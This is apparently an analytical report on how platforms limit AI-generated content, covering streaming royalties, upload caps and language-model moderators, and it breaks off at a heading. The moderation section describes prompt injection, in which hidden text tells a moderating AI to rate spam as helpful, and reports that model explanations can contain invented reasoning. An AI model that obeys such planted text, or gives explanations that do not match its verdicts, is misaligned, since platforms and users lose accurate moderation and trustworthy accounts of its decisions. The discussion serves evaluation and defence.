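Platforms do not agree on what counts as AI-generated, so a test based on origin is less objective than it looks. Gao and colleagues found that only nine of the 40 platforms defined the term or a related one. TikTok's definition includes any image, video or audio that AI has generated or modified. Pixiv, a site for artists, counts only work where AI carried out all or most of the production. If an illustrator draws a picture by hand and uses AI to clean up the background, the picture is AI-generated under TikTok's definition but not under Pixiv's. A test of origin also treats worthless and brilliant AI videos alike,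 and does not affect content farms that employ people instead of using AI.

Volume is easier to measure because a platform knows how many items each account has posted, but none of the measures in the table sets a maximum. YouTube's payment rule comes closest, though it is based on repetition rather than the number of videos. A channel that posts a different language lesson every day could qualify for payment, while one that has posted twenty nearly identical slideshows could be refused. Repetition is probably a better sign of low effort than quantity is, but AI makes it easy to vary a template. A producer could ask for new characters, settings and endings in every video without putting in any more thought.

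Quality is closest to what viewers care about and the hardest to define. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, tried to find out what ordinary users mean by slop. They collected 516 posts and comments containing "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, posted between January 2023 and October 2025. The first author grouped the ideas into themes, and the second author checked the themes and helped revise them.

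Users complained about defects in the videos, such as merged bodies, misspelled signs, plots that made no sense and invented celebrity deaths. They also objected to cruelty, especially to animals, and one asked why so many slop videos were about animal abuse. This fits YouTube's examples of off-putting content, which include animals in distress. Other themes were the role of recommendation algorithms, users' resistance to slop, and the entertainment some people got from it.

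Li and Banks define AI slop as "audience-contested AI-generated content" that has defects and that platforms' systems help spread. Under this definition, a video is slop partly because people disagree about it. This may accurately describe how people use the word, but a moderator cannot easily apply it. One AI-made video about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich cat received 186.5 million views. People can watch a video without enjoying it, but many may have enjoyed this one, and a platform that demoted it for poor quality would be overruling them.

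The study probably overstates hostility to AI videos, because people who enjoy them are less likely to call them slop, and one of the six forums was about AI failures. Some of the visible defects may disappear as video generators improve. A rule that relied on extra fingers or misspelled signs would then miss videos that were just as empty but looked better.

### How often detectors are wrong

Rules about whether content is AI-made depend on detection when creators don't label their work. Results in *Fusion Under Component Failure* imply that the paper's single AI-image detector wrongly flags at most about 0.8% of genuine images and its ensemble at most about 7%.

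The detectors' alerts would be much more reliable in a feed with more AI content than the 1% assumed in that comparison. If 21% of the images were synthetic, the share that Kapwing found among Shorts, about 97% of the single detector's alerts and 80% of the ensemble's would be correct. A detector could therefore work well on feeds with a lot of AI material and badly on a forum for wildlife photographers. This calculation assumes that the detectors work equally well on both kinds of image. It does not cover text or video, where detectors rely on different clues.

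Even a low error rate affects many people on a large platform. If YouTube received 16 million genuine videos a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.8% of them would make about 128,000 daily mistakes.

In May 2026, YouTube began automatically labeling videos when its software detects significant realistic AI content and the creator has not said whether they used AI. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* gives no error rate, but the company limited the harm from mistakes. A label alone does not affect whether YouTube recommends or pays for a video, and creators can usually correct a wrong label themselves. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can presumably remove an accurate label the same way. YouTube makes the label permanent if the creator used YouTube's own AI tools, or if the file contains metadata in the industry's C2PA format showing that AI generated the whole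 video.

A wrong flag harms a creator more on Instagram than on YouTube, because an Instagram post can lose recommendations until the creator adds a label or wins a review. Instagram therefore has more reason to publish the share of its flags that are wrong. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports how many posts carried its "AI info" label and had some user activity, such as someone seeing the label. These figures show how widely Meta uses the label but don't measure how often it is right.

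The 2024 complaints show that photographers who edit real pictures with AI tools are one group at risk, but they do not show how large the risk is. To measure it, Meta would have to test its system on images with known editing histories and report the results separately for untouched, lightly edited and fully generated ones.

### Platforms that supply the generators

Several companies that limit AI content also help people make it. Gao and colleagues found that 17 of the 40 platforms offered their own generative AI tools, and 14 of these had tools for creative content. Google has built its video generator Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts, and Meta has added its AI chatbot to Instagram and Facebook.

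YouTube has replied that it objects to mass production, not to AI. In its 2025 statement, it mentioned its own tools for dubbing videos and creating backgrounds, and said that creators who used them still had to follow the payment rules. At Meta, Facebook vice president Jagjit Chawla, cited by Li and Banks, said that Facebook treats slop the same way as content made by people and lets its algorithm respond to what users like.

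YouTube's position is coherent, since a company can offer a tool without promising to pay for everything people make with it. But these companies have a commercial reason to prefer narrow rules. A label or a ban on templates doesn't affect most uses of their tools, whereas a rule like Snapchat's discourages people from generating whole videos. Hutchinson argues that the platforms overestimated how much their audiences wanted AI features, and some have retreated. LinkedIn, for example, replaced its AI tool for enhancing posts with one that corrects grammar.

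A platform that supplies its own AI generator can enforce its rules more easily, because it can record what the tool produces instead of guessing. YouTube can therefore make its labels on such content permanent. But a platform could also favour content made with its own tools. Snapchat still recommends videos edited with its own AI tools, and it would be useful to check whether it treats similar edits made with a rival's software the same way.

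## Payment exclusions and upload limits for music, books and papers

A platform that limits how much publishers can earn or upload has less need to judge the quality of each item. Music streaming services have mainly tried to stop mass-produced tracks from earning money, although Tidal has banned fully AI-generated tracks. Amazon's self-publishing service and arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before journals review them, have capped uploads.

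### How fake listeners take money from musicians

Subscription music services typically pay royalties from a shared pool. If *R* is the royalty money for a month and *S* is the total number of streams, a track with *s* streams earns:

payment = *R* × *s* / *S*

Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* points out that every fake stream takes money from other artists because the pool is fixed. Suppose a pool of $1 million pays for 250 million genuine streams at 0.4 cents each. Someone who adds 10 million fake streams collects about $38,000, and everyone else's pay falls by almost 4%.

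Ten million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but the same number spread across 10,000 songs might not. A 2024 US indictment described a North Carolina musician who used this approach, controlling 1,040 accounts that each played about 636 songs a day. At half a cent a play, that came to more than $1.2 million a year. Prosecutors said he spread the plays across hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. AI reduced the cost of making the songs, but the fraud was in how he had them played.

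### Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams

Since 2024 Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. When it announced the rule, Spotify said tens of millions of tracks fell below this level and each earned an average of three cents a month. Together they received about $40 million a year, which now goes to the tracks above the threshold. Spotify also requires a minimum number of different listeners, but keeps the number secret so that fraudsters cannot aim for it.

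The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on a track's quality or on who made it. Under it, a huge catalogue earns nothing if each track gets only a few dozen plays. The rule does much less to stop a fraudster with many bots. The accounts in the indictment could produce about 241 million plays a year, enough to bring 241,000 tracks to 1,000 plays each.

Some honest musicians also lose money. At 0.4 cents a stream, a composer with 100 tracks that each get 900 plays a year loses about $360, while a musician who gets the same 90,000 plays from one song is paid in full.

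Spotify also deletes spam, and in September 2025 it said it had deleted over 75 million "spammy" tracks in twelve months, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, describes these as AI tracks, but people also make spam by uploading duplicates or very short recordings. In October 2026 Spotify stopped recommending another 50 million tracks but did not delete them, according to Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*. It is unclear from either total how many of the tracks were legitimate.

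### Half the uploads and very few of the listeners

Deezer, a French streaming service, began detecting and labelling AI-generated music in 2025. Its researchers reported that year that music generators leave small, regular peaks in a recording's frequency spectrum, which even a simple classifier can recognise. They had also found that altering a track, such as by shifting its pitch, could defeat a detector that was almost perfect on unaltered files.

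In April 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 44% of all new music, Music Business Worldwide reported. By June the number had risen to about 90,000 a day, and on the busiest days these tracks made up more than half of new uploads, according to PCWPlus.hu's *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and Deezer judged that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks had 2% of all streams and 85% of these were fake, genuine listening to AI music would be about 0.3% of all streams. The real share could be higher, since 85% is a maximum and depends on Deezer's own fraud detection. Even so, AI tracks make up a far larger share of uploads than of genuine listening.

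Deezer deals directly with royalty theft by removing fraudulent streams from its royalty calculations. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which had affected more than 42 million tracks by October 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Listeners will be able to exclude AI music from their searches by the end of the year.

In July Deezer announced that it would delete fully AI-generated tracks that were linked to fake streams or that nobody had played for six months. The six-month rule could make detection errors worse. If Deezer wrongly identifies a new musician's song as AI-generated, it stops recommending the song, which makes the song more likely to go unplayed for six months and be deleted.

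### Tidal stops paying, then bans

Tidal, a smaller service owned by the payments company Block, stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated recordings on June 29, 2026. On November 24 it announced that it would start removing them on December 9 and reject new ones. *Tidal to Delete 29 Million AI-Generated Songs* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the service had tagged about 27 million such tracks and expected to remove about 29 million, because more would arrive before the deadline.

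The months between the two measures provide a rough test of payment exclusion. AI tracks earned nothing on Tidal in the 90 days before the ban, yet they made up 43% of deliveries in that period and more than 60% on November 6. Tidal concluded that labels and lost royalties were not enough. But musicians usually use a distributor that sends each track to many services at once, so bulk uploaders have little reason to stop when one small service refuses to pay. It is also impossible to tell whether the exclusion had reduced the share, because there is no comparable figure from before June.

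Tidal said that 96% of the tagged tracks had no streams in three months. These tracks would have earned nothing under any payment rule. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) notes that unplayed tracks can still clutter searches or appear under the wrong artist's name, and that ending royalties does little about either problem. Tidal has removed more than 65,000 tracks suspected of copying artists' names.

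The ban also makes detection errors more serious. If Tidal wrongly tagged a song in the summer, the musician lost royalties on it, but fans could still play it. After the ban, they may not be able to play it at all.

*Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) reports that Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive puts its false-positive rate below 0.02%. According to GeekRadar, the tagged tracks were 6.3% of the catalogue, which implies that Tidal has about 400 million other recordings. If Tidal scanned them all, a false-positive rate of 0.02% would wrongly tag about 80,000 recordings, or 0.3% of the tagged tracks. If the true rate were 1%, the total would be about 4 million, or 15% of the tagged tracks. The ban's fairness therefore depends heavily on a figure from the company that sells the detector.

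Tidal attributed 94% of the tagged tracks to one music generator, Suno. Suno may be that dominant, or the detector may recognise Suno's output better than that of other generators.

### What counts as fully AI

YouTube's head of recorded-music business development announced on December 4, 2026, that the company was starting to exclude "fully AI" tracks from payments funded by YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). This exclusion is separate from YouTube's payment rules for repetitive videos. *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts* (Boles, 2026) reports that a track counts as fully AI only if AI generated all of it, so using AI to help with production does not disqualify a song.

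The excluded tracks may still earn advertising revenue. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, expected them to rely instead on YouTube's ordinary advertising programme, which requires original content. According to The A.V. Club's *YouTube is reportedly about to demonetize AI-generated music*, it was unclear whether they could earn advertising revenue.

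| Service | What the measure covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in 12 months, however they were made | No recording royalties |
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated tracks | No recommendations; deletion if linked to fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Tidal | Wholly AI-generated recordings | Removal from December 9, 2026 |
| YouTube | Fully AI-generated tracks | No share of subscription money |
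| Bandcamp | Music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI | Ban |

Tidal's *AI Policy* gives the clearest reason for a narrow definition. Tidal acts only on wholly AI-generated recordings because detection is limited and risks false positives, and it says it will cover "substantially" AI-generated ones as detectors improve. The policy applies to recordings, not compositions, so a band can perform a song that AI wrote.

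The narrow definition protects people who use AI for part of their work, but it also leaves a way around the rule. Someone could generate a song, sing one line over it and argue that the recording is no longer wholly AI-generated. Tidal discusses a track that is "99% AI-generated" and accepts that some such music may go unlabelled. Bandcamp, an online music shop, addressed this problem in January 2026 with the broader wording in the table, which CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026) quotes. But Bandcamp must then decide how much AI is "substantial", and reasonable people could disagree about a song with human lyrics and a generated backing track.

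### How a musician can object

On its form for reporting a wrong tag, Tidal invites appeals from artists who did not use AI to create the recording. That leaves out a singer who used AI for the drums, even though the rule is supposed to exempt partly AI-made recordings. The instructions also don't specify what evidence Tidal accepts or how soon it will answer, which matters more once a wrong tag can remove a song in its first week.

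On YouTube, a label and a loss of royalties are different decisions, so correcting an AI label does not necessarily restore the royalties.

Many musicians have to deal with a distributor first. MusicHub rejects recordings that break its AI policy. It gives artists seven days to begin an appeal and asks them to fill in a form about their use of AI. The music shop Traxsource labels AI tracks and admits that detection is "an imperfect science", but it was still finalising its process for challenging those labels.

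In October 2025, a musician wrote on an Apple forum that Apple Music and several other services had rejected his track, and that his distributor had told him it was AI-generated (*Apple Music mistakenly banned my music as AI generated*, 2025). He offered his project file, which he said would show how he had arranged and recorded the parts. Readers can't tell from the post whether the track was AI-generated, but the evidence he proposed was sensible, because a file with separate takes and edits can show how someone built a song, which the finished audio cannot. Musicians who expect disputes now have a good reason to keep such files.

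### Three books a day

Upload limits deal with a different problem. Even if nobody pays for mass-produced material, someone has to sort through it. Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, explain this with a simple model of a free video platform, which tests each new video on a small group of users. If users provide *T* test views a day, each view gives *c* units of information about quality, and there are *N* new videos, then the platform learns at most this much about each one:

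information per video = *cT* / *N*

A hundred times as many videos means a hundredth of the information about each, unless users spend more of their time watching untested videos.

Suppose instead that the tests stay accurate, promoting 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If 5% of new videos are good, about a third of the promoted videos will be good. If mass production reduces that share to 0.05%, fewer than one promoted video in 200 will be good. These numbers are illustrative. The same problem arises when editors or moderators have to read everything.

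The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* blocked more than 500 machine-generated submissions in the first twenty days of February 2023, then closed submissions to all writers because its editors could not keep up. A limit on submissions per person would have hurt honest writers less than closing submissions did, but it would have done little if the spam came from hundreds of people sending one story each.

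In September 2023 Amazon limited accounts on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. That allows 1,095 books a year, far more than even a very fast novelist could write. The limit mainly prevents one account from publishing hundreds of generated books overnight, and does not address the quality of the books it allows.

Amazon said that the limit would affect very few publishers and that they could ask for an exception. Without one, an archive that wants to reissue 5,000 out-of-print books would need more than four and a half years.

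### Two papers a month

arXiv chose a much tighter limit. From October 1, 2026, each submitter could post two papers a month, as arXiv announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). It described the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

Submissions then rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was a 4.4% increase in the first month of the cap.

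The total can increase despite the cap because the cap limits papers per submitter, not overall, and doesn't affect anyone who was already posting one or two a month. If AI helps many more people write one paper each, the total can keep growing while everyone obeys the rule. Authors can also divide submissions among themselves, so a group of four with six papers can stay within the limit if each of them submits one or two.

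Growth in submissions could also easily hide a real effect of the limit. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 2.9% a month, or roughly 1,200 papers at September's level. If 2% of September's papers had been over the limit, losing all of them would have removed about 800 papers, and the total would still have risen. October also tends to be a busy month.

One month of totals therefore can't show whether the cap failed. Nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received without it, and people had barely had time to change their habits. It would be more useful to know how many people submitted more than two papers in September, and what happened in October to any papers they had beyond the cap. Some of those papers may have waited until November, and co-authors may have submitted others. Some authors may also have combined several thin papers into one better paper, which would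 be a success even if the total kept rising.

The cap could also help moderators without reducing their total work, by keeping a few prolific submitters from taking up a large share of their time. To test this, arXiv would have to compare the time moderators spent per paper, and the number of papers with little substance they saw, before and after October.

The limit on submitters is most likely to hurt productive researchers who work alone. A mathematician with four finished papers has to hold two back for a month, and the delay can matter because researchers use arXiv's dates to show who had a result first. The head of a large laboratory may write far more papers but can ask students to submit them. Limiting authors instead would prevent this workaround, but it would also penalize members of large collaborations, whose names appear on many papers.

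### Losing money or waiting

An honest high-volume producer usually loses more from a payment exclusion than from a generous upload limit. The composer with 100 little-played tracks loses all the royalties on them under Spotify's rule, but could upload them all in 34 days under Amazon's limit. Under arXiv's tighter limit, posting 100 items would take more than four years, although people could still read the ones already posted.

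Payment exclusions also do little about people who don't need the payments. arXiv has no income to withhold because it doesn't pay authors, who post papers for recognition or to help their careers. On music services, a person who impersonates a singer may be satisfied with the attention, or a third party may be paying for the tracks.

Fraudsters can get around Spotify's threshold by concentrating fake plays on fewer tracks, which makes those tracks easier to notice. They can get around a ban on fully AI music by adding a little human work or altering the audio until the detector misses it. Tidal's request that distributors identify AI tracks is even easier to defeat. Boles reports that Tidal will reject a delivery whose metadata says that AI made the whole track, so such a track has a chance of getting through only if its metadata is false.

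Anyone with enough accounts can avoid an upload limit. A hundred accounts could publish 300 books a day on Amazon, which tries to prevent this by allowing each person only one account. arXiv also requires many newcomers to get an endorsement from an established researcher before they can submit, which makes a hundred false accounts hard to obtain. However, a prolific author can still avoid the limit by submitting through a co-author who has posted nothing that month.

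## Language models as content moderators

Enforcing a rule against repetitive videos, unlike enforcing an upload cap, requires judging what people upload. In 2025 and 2026 platforms began to give more of this work to language-model moderators, which are large language models that read a written policy and decide whether content breaks it. Companies and researchers have mostly tested these moderators on abuse, scams and hate speech, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well they would recognise low-quality content.

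### From labelled examples to written rules

The classifiers behind Panda and Facebook's clickbait filter learned from examples that people had labelled. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is never given the policy itself, so engineers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

A language-model moderator receives the policy as part of its input. Suppose a video site forbids slideshows that add no commentary to other people's pictures. For each decision, the software gives the model the rule and a transcript of the video. The model writes its reasoning, perhaps that the narrator only reads the captions aloud, and then gives a verdict. If it also rates its confidence that the video breaks the rule, the site can set thresholds, such as removing the video automatically above 95%, sending it to a person between 60% and 95%, and otherwise leaving it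 up. If the site later decides to allow slideshows of old paintings, it adds a sentence to the rule, and the model applies the revised rule in its next decision.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and that judges content against a written policy. OpenAI recommends it for new kinds of harm, nuanced rules, and platforms that have too few examples to train a classifier. Staff can also read the model's reasoning to see why it reached a verdict.

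The main drawback is the amount of computing power that language models need. In some of OpenAI's product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing power. For subjects such as self-harm, the company first uses a small, fast classifier to pick out relevant content and runs the language model only on that content, so the language model cannot catch anything the classifier misses.

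*CoPE* (2025), which presents a small policy-reading model, points out that most frontline human reviewers on large platforms are not allowed to use discretion. They follow very exacting written policies, which include instructions on when to pass a case to someone more senior. A model that applies the same policies is therefore taking over work that is closer to applying rules than to exercising judgment.

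The wording of the policy can matter a great deal. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested moderation in four areas, including misleading and offensive content, with and without a policy written by people. The policy raised the F1 score, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, in all eight comparisons. The gains ranged widely, from 0.714 to 0.740 in one comparison and from 0.509 to 0.877 in another. Shortening a machine-drafted policy lowered the score by about 0.01 to 0.02 in two of the areas, perhaps because the summary left out rare exceptions that decide borderline cases. A platform that edits its policy without first testing the new wording on old cases can therefore change many decisions unintentionally.

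### Scores against human labels

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In one, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it answered correctly under all of them. The other two used OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1 on the 2022 data | F1 on ToxicChat |
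|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal moderator | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a general model | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before training for moderation | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A score of 46% is less bad than it looks, because the model's accuracy on each policy could be much higher. For example, if each item came with five policies and the model judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, it would get all five right 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. It says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Trained classifiers were therefore not obsolete in 2025, though newer models may do better.

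The results of a much larger comparison look worse. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate 1.25 million news-site comments that people had already labelled. Haiku flagged 22.3% of the comments. It caught 65.1% of those that the human raters considered toxic and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the rest. These figures imply that the raters considered only about 7.6% of the comments toxic, and that roughly 78% of the comments Haiku flagged were not toxic by their standard.

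This is another example of the base-rate problem, but it also depends partly on Haiku's threshold between rude and toxic comments. A higher threshold for toxicity would have produced fewer flags. Haiku was also rating comments as a "careful content moderator", without a platform's full rulebook. The result is therefore a reason not to use a model's default standard of toxicity without adjusting it, but it is weaker evidence about a model given a detailed policy.

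Even when a model has the policy, its score depends heavily on which posts it is tested on. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), Gemma 4 received the full policy and had an F1 score of 92% on moderated posts but 52% on a random sample. A platform that tests its software only on posts its moderators have already acted on will probably overestimate how well it performs on everything else.

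### Slurs, languages and stated reasons

Some groups reclaim slurs by using them about themselves in a friendly or defiant way, and a moderator has to distinguish this from abuse. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested several models on posts containing such slurs and compared their answers with the majority view of human annotators. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, correctly identified none of the reclaimed uses and had the lowest overall accuracy of any model tested, at 37%. ShieldGemma, from another model family, did better than a general-purpose model from its own family. For some slurs, models from some families agreed with the annotators more often than chance, while models from others agreed less often than chance.

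A post could therefore stay up on one platform and be removed from another with the same rule, only because the platforms used different models. People who use the words about themselves are the most likely to suffer. Average accuracy can hide this because their posts are a small share of the total.

Differences between languages are harder to measure. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on multiple-choice knowledge questions in 14 languages, and at its highest reasoning setting the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI warns that this test does not directly measure moderation. But a model that does worse on exam questions in Yoruba will probably also be worse at interpreting jokes and insults in Yoruba.

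A written explanation also has to match what produced the verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it received, but gives no figure for how often this happens. A platform could test an explanation by changing the feature given as the reason. For example, if a video was rejected for repeating a template, an editor could replace the template and run the video through the model again. If the model still rejects it, the explanation was incomplete or wrong. Without such tests, staff and users may trust a fluent explanation more than they should.

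Content can also contain instructions aimed at the model. A spammer might hide a sentence in a page telling any AI system to classify the page as helpful. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted", which a system message had forbidden unless a secret condition was met. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. Both rates were lower than those of the ordinary models they came from. The test was in a chat setting, and OpenAI considers this kind of resistance less important for software that users don't talk to directly. But a moderation model still reads text written by the people it moderates, so they have the opportunity and a reason to insert such instructions.

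### Meta replaces its reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside companies for content review and more on advanced AI systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described these systems as built on large language models. Wallace (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta's goal was at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

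In Meta's early tests, one system caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing team had caught. Meta also said the systems covered languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered around 80 languages. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company promised to compare each model with its most experienced reviewers and use the model only after it had consistently beaten the existing system.

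The best argument for the change is that the existing system was not very good. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when Meta was removing millions of items a day. A reviewer who has seconds to decide about a post in unfamiliar slang will make mistakes, and more when tired. A model doesn't get tired, and using one means nobody has to look at graphic violence all day.

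Meta later said that its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. If reviewers got 10% of decisions wrong, the models would get 8.7% wrong, a useful but modest improvement. Meta has not published the error rates behind the percentage, and the average could hide that the models did much better on scams but worse on satire. In a convincing test, the models and reviewers would moderate the same randomly chosen posts, with reviewers working at their normal speed, and experts would judge the results without knowing which decisions came from the models.

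A platform can also lower its error rate and still make more errors. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision, its total will still rise if it makes over 15% more decisions, which is easy when each one costs less. Meta's *False Positive Volume* makes the same general point about mistaken enforcement.

Meta's overall figures are hard to compare with the 13% because Meta divides its mistaken removals by everything people posted, most of which nobody would think of removing. This makes any error rate look small. Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in the third quarter of 2025, but 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. For the following quarter, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that the rate of mistakes was consistent but the number of false positives had more than doubled.

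Meta calculates its precision from samples that people label, with a third person settling disagreements between two reviewers. It has also said that it will use AI to help measure how much forbidden content remains on its platforms. If the same sort of model both enforces the rules and measures what remains, content it fails to recognise could escape both enforcement and measurement.

Some Meta employees have been less enthusiastic about AI moderation than the company. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that some told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that others told the Guardian that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that some remaining teams had only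 half their former staff. These employees see failures that Meta doesn't publish, though they may also fear for their jobs. heise online adds that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch can change the outcome for some posts even if the rules stay the same.

The best-known mistakes of autumn 2026 are weak evidence about language-model moderators. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on its main day of action. Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting. The next day it said its network security systems had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles in bursts. Either explanation suggests that software for detecting suspicious activity caused the suspension, rather than a model misreading a policy.

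### The Instagram and Facebook bans of 2025

The mistaken bans of 2025 came before Meta's big shift to language models, but they show what can happen when a company relies heavily on automation to enforce severe rules and has few people available to correct its mistakes.

From spring 2025, Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had closed their accounts without cause, often after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. By early July, more than 100 people had contacted the BBC, according to a BBC report republished by RTC 89 FM. By August, when the BBC published *Angry, confused and worried about police*, that number had passed 500 and over 36,000 people had signed a petition.

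Meta never explained what had triggered the bans. It denied a wider problem but acknowledged a "technical error" that had suspended some Facebook Groups in June, including groups for keyboard enthusiasts, as Social Media Today reported. Lucia, a 21-year-old from Texas, wondered whether software had misjudged her age and that of an adult friend in a photograph of them in bikini tops, but Meta never told her which post had broken the rules.

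*Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) found that from July 18 Meta could close an account for liking or saving child abuse content. This rule change can't explain many of the reported bans, because they happened in the months before it.

The appeals process was erratic. Lucia regained her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. Yassmine Boussihmed, who had lost her dress shop's account in April, got it back the week the BBC asked about her. Meta suspended her personal account five minutes after she sent a grateful voice message.

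Meta banned Ryan, a former teacher in London, from Instagram in May, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologised for getting it wrong. Hours after the BBC asked about him, Meta banned him again, from both Instagram and Facebook. Two days later, it restored only the Facebook account.

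Ryan's case is hard to blame on the software alone, because a human reviewer could have corrected the mistake but confirmed it. The reviewer may have seen only the same misleading evidence, or deferred to the original decision. Adding a human reviewer doesn't help much if that person lacks the time or information to reach a different answer.

Meta did not publish how many of these bans it reversed. The BBC's cases are not a reliable basis for an estimate, because journalists choose people with convincing stories and their inquiries get Meta's attention. Meta reversed some bans quickly, which suggests that those mistakes were easy to see once someone looked. Other users were locked out for months or lost their accounts twice.

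In June 2026 the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its decisions, considered an account closure for the first time. The board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that more than 750 people submitted comments, many of them about similar accusations and appeals that no person seemed to review. In the case itself, Meta made the opposite error. It did not promptly review two posts in which a man with over 70,000 followers put a journalist's face under a bullseye, and it closed his account only after she complained to Meta employees she knew.

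### YouTube's terminations in November 2025

YouTube closed more than 12 million channels in the first nine months of 2025, including 7,456,811 between July and September, according to Clownfish TV's *YouTube Blames 'Southeast Asia' Scammers for Purging Over 7 Million Accounts*, which cites YouTube's report. YouTube attributed the rise in closures mainly to financial scams. Most of the closures were probably justified, but if one in a thousand was a mistake, YouTube wrongly closed about 12,000 channels.

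In early November, YouTube terminated Enderman, a technology channel with over 350,000 subscribers, because YouTube's systems had wrongly linked it to a Japanese channel. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the same false link had led YouTube to terminate several other channels, and that YouTube was restoring them. When YouTube terminates a channel, it also closes the owner's other channels so that spammers can't carry on elsewhere. This policy makes sense against link networks and counterfeit sellers, but when the link is false, YouTube punishes a creator for a stranger's behaviour, and nothing in the creator's own videos can explain the penalty.

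Nani Josh, an animator with 650,000 subscribers, lost his channel in mid-November for spam. "My appeal was rejected in 5 mins," he wrote in a post quoted by Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers' livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*. On December 10 he was still asking for a human review. PPC Land reported that other creators' appeals were also rejected within minutes, while YouTube's support account said that staff reviewed appeals manually.

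A fast rejection does not prove that software made the decision. A reviewer could confirm in less than five minutes that two accounts share a bank account, but nobody could assess the originality of hundreds of animations in that time. PiunikaWeb also reports that YouTube had admitted using AI to help process appeals. It is unclear whether this AI was a language model or how much it decided.

On November 13, YouTube said it had reviewed hundreds of the terminations that creators had publicised. It upheld most, overturned a small number and found no widespread bug, Creator Handbook reported. YouTube may well be right, since spammers also complain when their channels are terminated. But it was reviewing its own decisions and published no list of the cases for outsiders to check. It also did not say how many of the 12 million terminations it had reversed.

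Public complaints helped some creators. Search Engine Journal described a true-crime channel that returned after its owner tagged YouTube's support account on X. Each terminated channel gets only one formal appeal, so an owner with no audience elsewhere has few options if YouTube rejects that appeal in five minutes.

### When software decides the appeal

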